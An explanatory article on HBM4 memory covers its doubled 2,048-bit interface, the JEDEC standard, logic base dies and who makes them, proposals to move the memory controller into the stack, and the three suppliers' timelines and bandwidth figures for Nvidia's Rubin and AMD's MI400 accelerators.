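# HBM4 memory: the 2,048-bit interface, logic base dies and the Rubin generation

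## What is HBM4, and why did its interface double in width?

HBM4 is the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which DRAM chips are stacked vertically beside a processor and connected to it by thousands of short wires. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and HBM is the form used in AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models such as chatbots. JEDEC, the industry body that writes memory standards, published the HBM4 standard, JESD270-4, in April 2025. Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's MI400 series, the main new accelerators of 2026, both use HBM4. It moves data over 2,048 wires per stack, twice the 1,024 used by every earlier generation.

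### How a stack is built

A unit of HBM, called a stack, consists of several DRAM dies (bare chips) on top of a base die, which passes data between them and the processor. A "12-high" stack has twelve DRAM dies plus the base die. Power and signals travel up and down through metal-filled holes in the silicon, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), which take up room that memory cells could use. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, report that HBM3 from the Korean maker SK hynix holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, while the company's DDR4, a standard server memory, holds 0.296.

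The stack and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wires between them. HBM needs the interposer because an ordinary circuit board cannot hold so many fine wires. A circuit called a PHY sends and receives the electrical signals at each end of the wires. Behind the processor's PHY, a memory controller turns read and write requests into timed DRAM commands.

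The wires also have to be short, to save energy and time, so each stack must sit right against the processor's edge. Engineers call the length of edge available for these connections the shoreline. According to Patel and colleagues, memory gets two of the processor's four edges, and connections to the rest of the system take the other two. This leaves little room for more stacks, so extra capacity has to come from making each stack taller.

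Stack height is also limited, because the stack must be as tall as the processor die next to it, and a standard silicon wafer is 775 micrometres thick. JEDEC has raised its height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres, which makes room for sixteen DRAM dies without a new method of joining them. Each added die is another chance of a bad joint. If 99% of joints succeed, about 92% of 8-high stacks survive assembly, but only about 85% of 16-high stacks do. This estimate leaves out small misalignments that build up from layer to layer.

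### Why text generation waits for memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the processor reads from memory the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the KV cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. Patel and Singh (2026) estimate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that this takes one or two arithmetic operations per byte read. By their figures, Nvidia's B200, a previous-generation accelerator, can do about 280 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so most of its arithmetic units sit idle while it generates text for a single user.

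Tokens per second therefore cannot exceed memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. The B200 reads 8 terabytes per second (TB/s) from eight stacks, so it can produce at most 57 tokens per second for one user, no matter how fast it computes. Eight HBM4 stacks at the standard's top speed would raise that limit to about 117.

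Real systems can fall below this bound or exceed it. Reading the KV cache slows them down, and for a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model the cache takes up 43 GB in a 128,000-token conversation. Serving many users at once helps because each read of the weights then produces a token for every user, although each user still has a separate cache. Storing the weights in four bits instead of sixteen raises the bound fourfold, which Patel and Singh rate as worth more than a hardware generation. Even so, bandwidth is still scarce. When Han, Choi and colleagues (2026) profiled a 175-billion-weight model in *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM*, token generation ran close to the memory's peak bandwidth throughout, while processing the user's prompt, which handles many tokens in parallel, reached the peak only briefly.

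Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors increased by a factor of 80 on one standard measure, while their memory bandwidth increased by a factor of only 17 (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

### Width times speed

Two numbers determine how much data a stack can deliver: the width of its interface, meaning the number of data wires, and the pin speed, the data rate of one wire in gigabits per second (Gb/s). Dividing by eight turns bits into bytes:

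bandwidth per stack (GB/s) = interface width × pin speed ÷ 8

Rambus, a designer of memory controllers, uses a pin speed of 9.6 Gb/s for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. At that speed, HBM3E's 1,024-bit interface provides 1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = 1,229 GB/s, or about 1.23 TB/s. At the HBM4 standard's top rate of 8 Gb/s per pin, the 2,048-bit interface provides 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s, or about 2.05 TB/s.

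Reading an entire 36 GB stack takes about 29 milliseconds with HBM3E and 18 with HBM4. An accelerator reads all its stacks in parallel, so adding more does not shorten this time. If a model fills the memory and generating each token requires reading every byte, each token takes at least that long.

Ma and Patterson give the history, with a slightly higher maximum for HBM3E:

| Generation | Year | Data wires | Top pin speed (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) |
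|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 |

For a decade, all of HBM's bandwidth gains came from faster pins. The HBM4 standard doubles the interface width but runs each pin slower than HBM3E, so bandwidth rises by only about two thirds.

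### What JESD270-4 specifies

The standard divides the 2,048 data wires into 32 independent channels, twice as many as in HBM3. Each channel has two pseudo-channels, which share command wires but carry data separately. Each of the 64 pseudo-channels has 32 data wires and can deliver 32 GB/s at the top rate.

The standard allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 dies, with 24 or 32 gigabits (Gb) per die. At eight bits to the byte, a 24 Gb die holds 3 GB, so a stack of twelve holds 36 GB. A 32 Gb die holds 4 GB, so a stack of sixteen holds 64 GB, the largest capacity the standard allows.

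Manufacturers can also choose supply voltages of 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 or 0.9 volts for the circuits that drive the data wires (VDDQ), and 1.0 or 1.05 volts for the core (VDDC). The energy needed to charge a wire rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so charging it to 0.7 volts takes about 40% less energy than charging it to 0.9. However, a lower voltage leaves a smaller margin for telling a one from a zero.

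The remaining item is refresh management. DRAM stores each bit as a small electrical charge that leaks away, so every row of cells needs a periodic refresh. Between refreshes, a program that activates (opens for reading) one row very many times in quick succession can flip bits in the rows next to it, a fault called RowHammer. An attacker can do this on purpose to corrupt data. Smaller cells are easier to disturb. Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, report that the number of activations needed fell from about 140,000 on a single row in 2014 to about 4,800 on each of the two rows beside the target row in 2020. In recent tests of DDR5, the current server memory, it has stayed between 5,000 and 12,000. An attacker can fit 620,000 activations of a DDR5 bank (a separately operating block of rows) into one 32-millisecond refresh period, far more than an attack needs. Stacking the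 dies does not prevent these bit flips. Olgun and Osseiran (2023), in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, caused them in six real HBM2 chips.

*Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) describes how an HBM4 controller counts the activations in each bank and issues a refresh-management command when the count reaches a threshold. JESD270-4 adds directed refresh management, which is more precise. In DDR5, which already has it, the controller marks a suspicious row and the DRAM refreshes that row's neighbours. The controller cannot identify the neighbours itself because the physical order of the rows is internal to the DRAM chip. The command stalls at least eight DDR5 banks for 240 nanoseconds, and it protects only if the controller marks the right rows, which is still hard to do. Taneja and Qureshi estimated the undisclosed settings of the detector in one of Microsoft's server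 processors and calculated that an attack spread over several parts of the memory could defeat it in about a second.

### Wider or faster

With the old 1,024 wires, HBM4 would have needed 16 Gb/s per wire to deliver 2.05 TB/s. Dan Kochpatcharin of the chipmaker TSMC described the designers' alternative in 2023, in AnandTech's *HBM4 in Development, Organizers Eyeing Even Wider 2048-Bit Interface*: "instead of doubling the speed, they doubled the [interface] pins".

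The interposer is the first thing to limit speed. Its wires lie so close together that each picks up some of its neighbours' signals (crosstalk), and faster data leaves the receiver less time to tell a one from a zero. The Signal Integrity Journal summarises a 2025 engineering study in which conventional interposer layouts performed poorly above 7.2 Gb/s. A new shielding pattern raised the speed to 9.8 Gb/s. Further layout changes and extra circuits to clean up distorted signals raised it to 12.8 Gb/s, still well short of 16 Gb/s.

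The DRAM dies also limit bandwidth, as *RoMe* (Nam, Baek and colleagues, 2025) explains. A bank delivers data in 32-byte pieces, the size GPU caches work with. Larger pieces would often include data the processor does not need. Running the bank's internal clock faster takes a lot of energy and chip area, so that clock has risen only modestly over the generations. With both the size and the rate of the pieces nearly fixed, more bandwidth has to come from more banks working at once. Earlier generations split the same 1,024 wires into narrower, faster channels. HBM4 keeps HBM3's channel width and doubles the number of channels, so a bank does not have to work any faster than before.

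The wider interface also has drawbacks. Each HBM4 channel needs 18 command wires besides its 64 data wires, which adds 576 wires per stack. The PHY also grows. Tom's Hardware reports figures from the chip design firm GUC of 11 square millimetres for HBM3E and 15 for HBM4E, the planned successor that keeps HBM4's width. Alphawave Semi (2024), which designs such circuits, expected HBM4 to occupy the same length of die edge as its predecessor. Twice as many wires would then have to fit along that edge, and the tighter packing brings back some of the crosstalk that slower pins were meant to avoid. Samsung says, in a release carried by Design & Reuse, that doubling the connections also created power and heat problems, which it addressed with low-power circuits in the DRAM dies.

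Whether a wide or a fast interface is better depends on what the designer is short of. Yogananda and Li simulated an HBM4 stack with its wide interface replaced by a link with half as many wires, each four times as fast. The fast link freed 61% of the shoreline that the stack occupies, but it added about 20 nanoseconds to each access. It also used 1.2 picojoules per useful bit, compared with 0.9 for the wide interface, which at full bandwidth is roughly 20 watts per stack instead of 15. These energy figures assume that the fast link uses 0.6 picojoules for every bit it sends, including addresses and packet headers. Below 0.45, it would use less energy than the wide interface, and they cite one design at 0.19. The case for a wide interface is therefore strong with today's links but could weaken if links become more efficient.

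JEDEC is also preparing SPHBM4, a variant that uses the same DRAM dies but sends the data over 512 wires instead of 2,048, at four times the rate per wire, according to Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*. Because it has fewer wires, the stack can sit on an ordinary organic package substrate without a silicon interposer.

### From 6.4 to 8 Gb/s

In July 2024, JEDEC announced that its committee had initially agreed on HBM4 speeds of up to 6.4 Gb/s per pin and was still discussing higher ones. At 6.4 Gb/s, a stack would have delivered 1.64 TB/s, only a third more than HBM3E despite using twice as many wires. The final standard raised the speed to 8 Gb/s, which is still slower per pin than HBM3E. Manufacturers have since exceeded both speeds. Samsung (2026) announced in February 2026 that it was shipping HBM4 at 11.7 Gb/s.

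According to JEDEC's 2024 announcement, a single controller can work with both HBM3 and HBM4, but HBM4 stacks have a larger footprint, and the two footprints need different interposers. An HBM4 stack therefore can't simply replace an HBM3 one. JEDEC's April 2025 release describes "backwards compatibility with existing HBM3 controllers", which is commonly misread to mean that the stacks are interchangeable. James (2025), in *JEDEC Officially Releases HBM4 Memory Standard*, read it roughly that way and wrote that users could adopt HBM4 "without re-architecting the platform".

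A company can develop one controller that handles both HBM3 and HBM4 and use it in two products. But nobody can upgrade an accelerator already built for HBM3 by swapping in HBM4 stacks, because its PHY is designed for 1,024 data wires and its interposer's contacts are in the wrong places.

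## What does a logic base die do, and who makes it?

The base die relays all data between the DRAM dies and the processor. *DL-PIM* (2025), a paper on processing data inside memory, describes three main areas on the die: the PHY, a central field of TSVs and a block of test circuits. In a standard HBM4 system, the base die only passes on commands from the memory controller, which is on the processor.

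The PHY is the largest block on a standard base die, and most of the die is passive wiring, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers a Samsung conference talk. Between the TSVs and the PHY, signals pass through repeaters, small amplifiers that use power and add delay. In Samsung's figures, both the power use and the delay fall with each newer logic process.

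### Why a DRAM process falls short

Up to HBM3E, memory makers built the base die in a DRAM process. A DRAM process has to produce capacitors that hold their charge, and it has larger, slower transistors and fewer layers of metal wiring than a logic process. In *ISSCC 2026*, Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026) cite the smaller transistors and extra wiring layers as advantages of Samsung's switch to a logic process.

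These weaknesses matter more in HBM4, because twice as many data wires cross the die and each needs its own driver circuit. Faster transistors can drive a wire at a lower voltage. Samsung cut the voltage on the data wires from 1.1 volts in HBM3E to 0.75 volts in HBM4. Charging energy scales with the square of the voltage, so charging one wire takes about 54% less energy. If the wires are otherwise alike, charging 2,048 of them takes slightly less energy than charging 1,024 did in HBM3E.

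Timing also gets harder because signals from different DRAM dies arrive with slightly different delays, and HBM4 has 32 channels to align instead of 16. Samsung's stack measures each channel's delay after power-up and corrects for it. Ahmad and colleagues report that this correction alone raised the data rate from 7.8 to 9.4 Gb/s per pin. Without it, the stack would have fallen short of the standard's 8 Gb/s.

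A logic process also leaves room for better testing. Samsung's HBM3E base die could run only a small set of fixed test patterns. Its HBM4 base die can issue any sequence of standard DRAM commands at full interface speed, so engineers can imitate a real workload and find rare faults earlier in manufacturing.

### Who makes the base dies

The move to logic processes, which Han and colleagues list among HBM4's major changes, was the makers' choice and not part of the standard. JEDEC named no manufacturing process when it announced JESD270-4, and the three suppliers each use a different one. In the first generation of HBM, a DRAM maker could leave out the base die.

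SK hynix announced in April 2024 that it would switch from its own process to one from TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips for others). It wanted to fit more functions into the limited space. At a TSMC event in 2026 it showed HBM4 with a TSMC base die, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration* (2026). Samsung has its own foundry and uses its 4 nm process. (Such names label process generations, and a smaller number means a newer, denser one.)

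Micron designs and manufactures both the base die and the DRAM dies for HBM4 in-house, its chief executive said in the company's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). For HBM4E, TSMC will manufacture both its standard and custom base dies, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

| Maker | HBM4 base die | HBM4E base die |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | TSMC, 12 nm class | TSMC, with 3 nm reportedly under consideration |
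| Samsung | Samsung's own foundry, 4 nm | Samsung's own foundry, 4 nm |
| Micron | Micron's own factories | TSMC, process not announced |

TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026) relays Korean press reports on the HBM4E plans of SK hynix and Samsung. SK hynix may use more than one process, keeping 12 nm for mainstream servers and using 3 nm for top Nvidia and Google accelerators, according to an earlier report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Unveils Custom C-HBM4E Details* (2025).

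Samsung's and Micron's own statements show that TSMC does not make HBM4 base dies for all three companies, though TSMC did name all three as HBM4 partners in 2024. Some accounts say it does, including Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4*, which adds that a DRAM process could hardly have handled the wiring.

Micron's process is less clear. The company calls it "advanced CMOS", a term that covers the transistors in both DRAM and logic chips. A Korean newspaper cited in TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025) called it a DRAM process and warned that Micron could fall behind. A month later, Micron said it had shipped samples running at over 11 Gb/s per pin. A memory maker therefore doesn't need an outside foundry to exceed the standard's speed, although Micron's move to TSMC for HBM4E suggests that it sees limits to its own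 process.

### What a newer process buys

In May 2024, TSMC offered memory makers two processes for HBM4 base dies, N12FFC+ (12 nm class) and N5 (5 nm class). According to TSMC figures reported in *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes* (Shilov, 2024), a circuit built in N5 takes up 39% of the area it needs in N12FFC+. It can run 55% faster at the same power, or use 35% of the power at the same speed.

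A denser process shrinks the circuits on the base die but not the die itself, which has to support the DRAM dies above it. The maker therefore pays the newer process's higher price for the whole die, including the space left unused. The cheaper process can be the sensible choice for a base die that only relays signals.

Estimates of the cost conflict. The Korean newspaper Business Post, cited by TrendForce, reported that TSMC's dies could make up as much as 20% of SK hynix's HBM4 production costs, and expected Samsung to gain an advantage by making its own. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that Samsung's 4 nm die costs more than either SK hynix's or Micron's, even with an internal discount. Their conclusion is more persuasive for HBM4 because it accounts for the processes the companies actually chose. It may not hold for HBM4E if SK hynix moves to 3 nm.

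### Moving the memory controller into the stack

A custom base die uses the spare area. The simplest kind adds circuits, such as a cache (a small, fast store for recently used data), behind the standard interface, so an ordinary HBM4E controller can still operate the stack. The more ambitious kind, which TSMC, Samsung and Nvidia favour, changes how the processor and the memory communicate.

In a standard system, the controller on the processor works out which channel, bank, row and column hold the requested data. It then sends a command to open the row and another to read from it, each when the DRAM's timing rules allow. Every command crosses the interposer, and the data comes back over the wide interface.

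With the controller in the base die, the processor sends only a short message with the address and type of request. The controller turns this into DRAM commands, collects the data and sends it back. The messages don't have to follow the DRAM's timing rules, so the designer can replace the wide interface with a link that has fewer, faster wires. The DRAM dies stay the same, but the processor needs a matching link and can no longer use standard HBM.

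Moving the memory controller to the base die frees space on the GPU. Financial News (2026) reports Samsung's estimate that the controller takes up 5 to 10% of a GPU's area and that moving it could raise performance by 10 to 20%. These figures are consistent if compute cores fill about half the chip and performance grows with the number of cores. Generating text for a single user would gain much less, since memory already limits its speed.

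Samsung is also considering using the base die to hold sensors for heat and ageing, connections to additional memory outside the stack, and spare memory to replace faulty DRAM cells. The die could also do some of the computing, though Tom's Hardware points out that compilers and operating systems would have to change before programs could use processing circuits in the memory.

### The Riverside simulations

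In November 2026, Yogananda and Li of the University of California, Riverside, published the first systematic comparison of where to put the controller's functions. They simulated one HBM4 channel and scaled the results to a full stack. They did not build a chip, but estimated area and power by designing the controller's circuits for an old 45 nm process and projecting the results to 14 nm.

They compared four placements. One leaves the whole controller on the processor. Another moves only maintenance, meaning refresh and RowHammer protection, and keeps the wide interface. The remaining two use the narrow link. One of these moves scheduling (choosing and timing the DRAM commands) along with maintenance, and the other moves the complete controller. The table gives their results per stack, with power and temperature for a 16-high stack reading data continuously:

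| Functions in the base die | Processor area saved (mm²) | Shoreline saved | Added delay (ns) | Added base die power (W) | Peak DRAM temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.0 |
| Maintenance | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 85.3 |
| Maintenance and scheduling | 15.58 | 61% | 20.1–22.8 | 1.77 | 89.1 |
| Complete controller | 16.85 | 61% | 20.1–22.8 | 1.94 | 89.5 |

Replacing the wide PHY accounts for almost 90% of the largest area saving, which is 16.85 square millimetres. Moving the controller's own circuits and buffers contributes only 1.79 square millimetres. Yogananda and Li assume a PHY of 20 square millimetres, and with a PHY of 15 the total saving drops to 11.85.

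The shoreline figure assumes memory running at the standard's 8 Gb/s per pin. They calculate it as follows:

shoreline saved = 1 − 2 × (bandwidth per mm of the wide interface ÷ bandwidth per mm of the link)

The formula includes a factor of two because the link has full capacity in each direction, and its bandwidth per millimetre counts both directions together. The wide interface carries 2.05 terabits per second per millimetre and the link 10.5, which gives a saving of 61%. Faster pins make the wide interface denser, while the link needs more wires to match its bandwidth, so the saving falls to 37% at 13 Gb/s. At 11.7 Gb/s, the speed of the HBM4 that Samsung ships, the same formula gives about 43%, so today's products would gain noticeably less than the headline figure.

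The added delay is about twice the link's one-way travel time, which the paper sets at 10 nanoseconds. With enough wires and buffers, bandwidth stays the same. If the travel time rises to 40 nanoseconds, continuous reading slows to 84–93% of its normal rate because the buffers can't hold enough requests to cover the wait.

Whether the base die runs hotter or cooler depends mainly on how much energy the link uses per bit. At 0.6 picojoules per bit, the complete controller and its link add 1.94 watts and warm the hottest DRAM die by 4.5 °C. At 0.3 picojoules, the base die uses 0.96 watts less than a standard one, and the peak temperature drops to 82.8 °C. The break-even point is 0.4 picojoules, slightly below the 0.45 at which the link matches the wide interface's energy use, because the base die also powers the controller.

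Their thermal model multiplies the added power by a single thermal resistance, so it cannot show hot spots. Memory makers are planning for these. Samsung expects the power density of the PHY area to rise from 0.5 to over 2 watts per square millimetre between HBM4E and HBM5, and proposes a dedicated path for the heat. ServeTheHome reports that SK hynix plans to embed a cooling part in the link's hottest area to cut thermal resistance by more than 30%.

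Moving only the maintenance functions is the cautious option, but it frees just 1.63% of the command slots in a 16-high stack and raises bandwidth by less than 0.2%. A full controller in the stack can also help when two compute dies share the memory. If each die has a fixed half of the channels, one half sits idle whenever only one die is busy. Sharing all the channels raised throughput by up to 1.72 times in the simulations. A shared controller on the processor did almost as well, so the gain comes from sharing, not from the controller's location.

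### NVHBM and C-HBM4E

In August 2026, Nvidia announced NVHBM, a base die design containing its own memory controller. The company promises up to 30% more bandwidth per stack and 15% lower HBM power than standard HBM4E. A technical post from Nvidia adds that the PHY and its supporting circuits take up to 67% less area, and puts the resulting gain in area for computing at 25% in some passages and 30% in others. All of these figures come from Nvidia, and HBM4E was not yet in mass production.

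The area claim is plausible, because the narrow link in the Riverside model takes up 4.93 square millimetres on the processor, also 67% less than a 15-square-millimetre PHY. The bandwidth claim is harder to explain. Yogananda and Li found no bandwidth gain from moving the controller, since the connections inside the stack stay the same. Most of Nvidia's extra 30% would therefore have to come from running those connections faster, but the company does not break the figure down.

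Nvidia also says the power saving would make room for up to 15,000 more accelerators in a one-gigawatt data centre. If each accelerator draws 2,000 watts, such a centre can power 500,000, so 15,000 more is a 3% gain. This implies that HBM uses about a fifth of an accelerator's power.

Only partners in NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's programme for connecting other companies' chips to its systems, can get NVHBM. The first is Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company. Amazon has said that its Trainium4 accelerator will support NVLink Fusion, but neither Amazon nor Nvidia has said which chip will use NVHBM. The chip firm Marvell announced much the same design in December 2024, in collaboration with all three memory makers. In TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*, the analyst Neil Shah said that the distribution is new but the technology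 is not.

TSMC's version, C-HBM4E, combines standard HBM4E DRAM dies with a custom base die built in N3P, a 3 nm-class process. The base die includes the memory controller and runs at 0.75 volts, compared with 0.8 volts for TSMC's 12 nm HBM4 base dies. TrendForce reports that TSMC puts the N3P die's power efficiency at twice that of the DRAM process used for HBM3E, and the 12 nm die's at about 1.5 times. Moving from 12 nm to N3P therefore improves efficiency by roughly a third.

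Nvidia plans to use custom HBM in its own accelerators starting with Feynman, the generation due in 2028, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026). The article says the control logic will move from the base die into the GPU. Nvidia says that NVHBM moves it from the GPU into the base die, and that its future GPUs will use the same technology. Nvidia's account is more reliable, although the company has not said which GPU will use the technology first.

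### The price of a custom design

With HBM4E, SK hynix and Micron will both depend on TSMC for the base die, which every stack needs. TSMC also makes most of the accelerators that use those stacks, so a shortage of its capacity could delay both the memory and the processors. Only Samsung can make the whole stack itself. It is reportedly designing custom base dies in processes as advanced as 2 nm, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Moves Custom HBM Logic Die to 2nm Foundry Process* (2026).

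A custom stack also makes its buyer and seller depend on each other. A memory maker can sell standard HBM4 to any customer whose accelerator accepts it, but if a customer cuts its order for stacks built with its private link, other customers can't use them. The customer has to test and approve the design again with each additional supplier. Micron expects custom HBM4E to earn higher margins than standard HBM4E, so customers will probably pay more for it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron is nevertheless starting with a standard HBM4E and will follow with custom versions.

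Several memory makers will offer the same Nvidia design, NVHBM, so a company such as Amazon won't have to adapt its chip to each supplier. But Amazon would then rely on Nvidia, a competitor in AI accelerators, for its memory controller.

JEDEC's planned SPHBM4 avoids that problem, because its narrow link would be an open standard. In Electronic Design, Kevin Donnelly of Eliyan estimates that three such stacks could serve a 25-millimetre processor edge that now has room for two. The processor would still need a new PHY, but its designer could buy memory from any maker that adopts the standard.

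## How did the three suppliers fare, and what memory did Rubin and MI400 get?

A new memory product earns little money until its maker has sent out samples, declared itself ready for mass production, passed qualification (the customer's own testing and approval) and finally begun shipping in volume. SK hynix was the first to send HBM4 samples, but Samsung announced volume shipments before SK hynix did.

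### From samples to volume

In March 2025, a month before JEDEC published the HBM4 standard, SK hynix announced that it had sent customers 12-high samples. In September 2025 it said it had finished development and was ready to mass-produce HBM4 running at more than 10 Gb/s per pin. That statement was about its own factories and did not mean that Nvidia had approved the part.

Nvidia asked for memory running at more than 11 Gb/s per pin, so all three makers had to rework their designs, according to a TrendForce report cited in 3DTested's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher*. The engineering samples that SK hynix and Samsung delivered in late 2025 were reportedly too slow for the new target. Samsung was slightly ahead in qualification because of its newer base die, according to the same article.

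The redesigns were reportedly the main reason HBM4 ran late, although Nvidia insisted that Rubin was on schedule. TrendForce had earlier passed on a rumour of a delay with a cause other than memory. It said Rubin would slip by four to six months because Nvidia needed a second tape-out, which means sending a revised chip design to the factory. Nvidia denied that too. By the time Rubin entered production, Nvidia had samples from all the major DRAM makers, according to a Taiwanese press report cited in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPUs enter production*.

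Samsung announced its first volume shipments in February 2026. In its first-quarter results, it said it had begun volume sales of HBM4 for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's platform of Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs, according to 박 (2026) in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. Micron announced volume production in March, with 12-high stacks of up to 2.8 TB/s, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design Spec Issues* notes. In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that all three makers had qualified. SK hynix began its own volume shipments late that month, according to press reports, whereas the Samsung and Micron dates come from the companies themselves. "Volume" has no fixed threshold, so a gap of a few months between announcements is weak evidence of who shipped more.

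The makers do not publish how many HBM4 stacks they ship, so market shares are estimates. A Counterpoint Research forecast that circulated in January 2026, made before any of the three had announced volume shipments, gave SK hynix 54% of the year's HBM4 market, Samsung 28% and Micron 18%. If SK hynix really started four months after Samsung, the forecast may overstate its share.

### How Rubin's bandwidth rose and fell

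Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks, so its pin speed in Gb/s is its total bandwidth in GB/s divided by 2,048. Nvidia has published four main figures:

| Date | Bandwidth per Rubin GPU (TB/s) | Pin speed (Gb/s) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 | 6.3 |
| September 2025 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| January 2026 | 22 | 10.7 |
| October 2026 | 19.2 | 9.4 |

The first figure matches the 6.4 Gb/s that JEDEC's committee initially agreed on, with the total rounded down. In June 2025 AMD promised 19.6 TB/s for its MI400 series. Three months later, SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* reports, Nvidia raised Rubin's bandwidth to 20.5 TB/s. The Rubin figure rose again in January 2026.

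TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* and Zuhair's *NVIDIA Is Feeling the Heat From AMD Instinct MI455X AI Chips* both attribute the January increase to competition with AMD. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but the timing fits, and both new figures were slightly above AMD's.

Running the memory faster also takes more power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* described an unconfirmed report that Nvidia had raised Rubin's power limit by about 500 watts, to 2,300 watts. The article suggested that some of the extra power could go to faster HBM4 and PHYs.

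In late October 2026, Nvidia lowered Rubin's HBM4 bandwidth to 19.2 TB/s, 12.7% below the January target. Each stack now delivers 2.4 TB/s, still 17% more than the JEDEC standard's top rate. The capacity stayed at 288 GB, in eight stacks of 36 GB, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026).

The total memory bandwidth of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, fell from 1,580 to 1,400 TB/s. Nvidia lists the rack's memory capacity as 20.7 TB. It also cut the bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between GPUs, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per GPU, raised the bandwidth of the ordinary network by 12.5%, and left the GPU's arithmetic speed unchanged.

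For a 70-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight, the cut lowers the maximum speed for one user from 157 tokens per second to 137. That is still well above the B200's 57, but a customer who planned around the January figure would need about 15% more GPUs for the same total memory bandwidth.

### Why Nvidia lowered the figure

Nvidia told the technology site Wccftech that the earlier numbers were preliminary design targets and that the final ones are what the system can sustain in qualified volume production, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). A footnote on an earlier version of Nvidia's page for its eight-GPU systems supports the first claim, as it marks the Rubin figures as preliminary and subject to change.

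Nvidia added that outside testers had always measured Rubin at the production speeds, so their benchmark results don't need revising. It also said that some of these results had been public for months. If so, Rubin hardware was running at the lower speeds while Nvidia still advertised the higher ones. In July 2026, for example, an Nvidia post still gave the rack's NVLink bandwidth as 260 TB/s, a figure it later cut to 216 TB/s.

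PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* points out that Nvidia did not say whether production fell short of the target because of HBM4 production or supply.

Outside reports had blamed the memory makers before the official cut. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* cites the hardware site TechPowerUp, which wrote that suppliers were struggling to reach 22 TB/s. It expected early shipments to deliver about 20 TB/s, close to the final figure. Wccftech relayed a rumour that blamed the base dies of Micron and SK hynix.

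The makers' announcements seem to contradict this because a maker can announce a top speed that only some of its stacks reach. Eight of Micron's stacks at 2.8 TB/s would provide 22.4 TB/s, and eight of Samsung's at 11.7 Gb/s would provide 24 TB/s. Nvidia needs hundreds of thousands of stacks that hold their speed for years beside a hot processor. It also sells every rack with the same specification, so the slowest stacks it accepts from any supplier limit the bandwidth it can promise. A target of 9.4 Gb/s lets more stacks pass than one of 10.7 Gb/s.

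Slower memory stacks probably account for some of the HBM4 cut, but no public evidence shows how much. They cannot account for all of it, because NVLink does not use HBM and lost an even larger share of its bandwidth. The NVLink cut suggests that Nvidia also left more margin in its own circuits, or that the system could not run every link at its target speed within its power limit.

### The larger cut to the eight-GPU system

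Nvidia also sells Rubin on a board called the HGX Rubin NVL8, which holds eight GPUs and works with ordinary x86 server processors. Nvidia cut the board's specified memory bandwidth by 26%, from 176 to 130 TB/s, and its capacity from 2.3 to 2 TB. It also lowered the specified training performance by 4 to 7%, depending on the number format. Nvidia's *DGX Rubin NVL8* had already listed a reduced bandwidth of 160 TB/s for the DGX version, Nvidia's own complete server.

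The new figures work out to about 250 GB and 16 TB/s for each of the eight GPUs, compared with 288 GB and 19.2 TB/s per GPU in the rack. The most likely explanation is that these GPUs use seven stacks instead of eight. Seven 36 GB stacks hold 252 GB, or 2.02 TB for the whole board. At the rack's pin speed, the board would deliver 134 TB/s, which Nvidia could have rounded to 130, just as it seems to have rounded the rack's 1,382 TB/s to 1,400.

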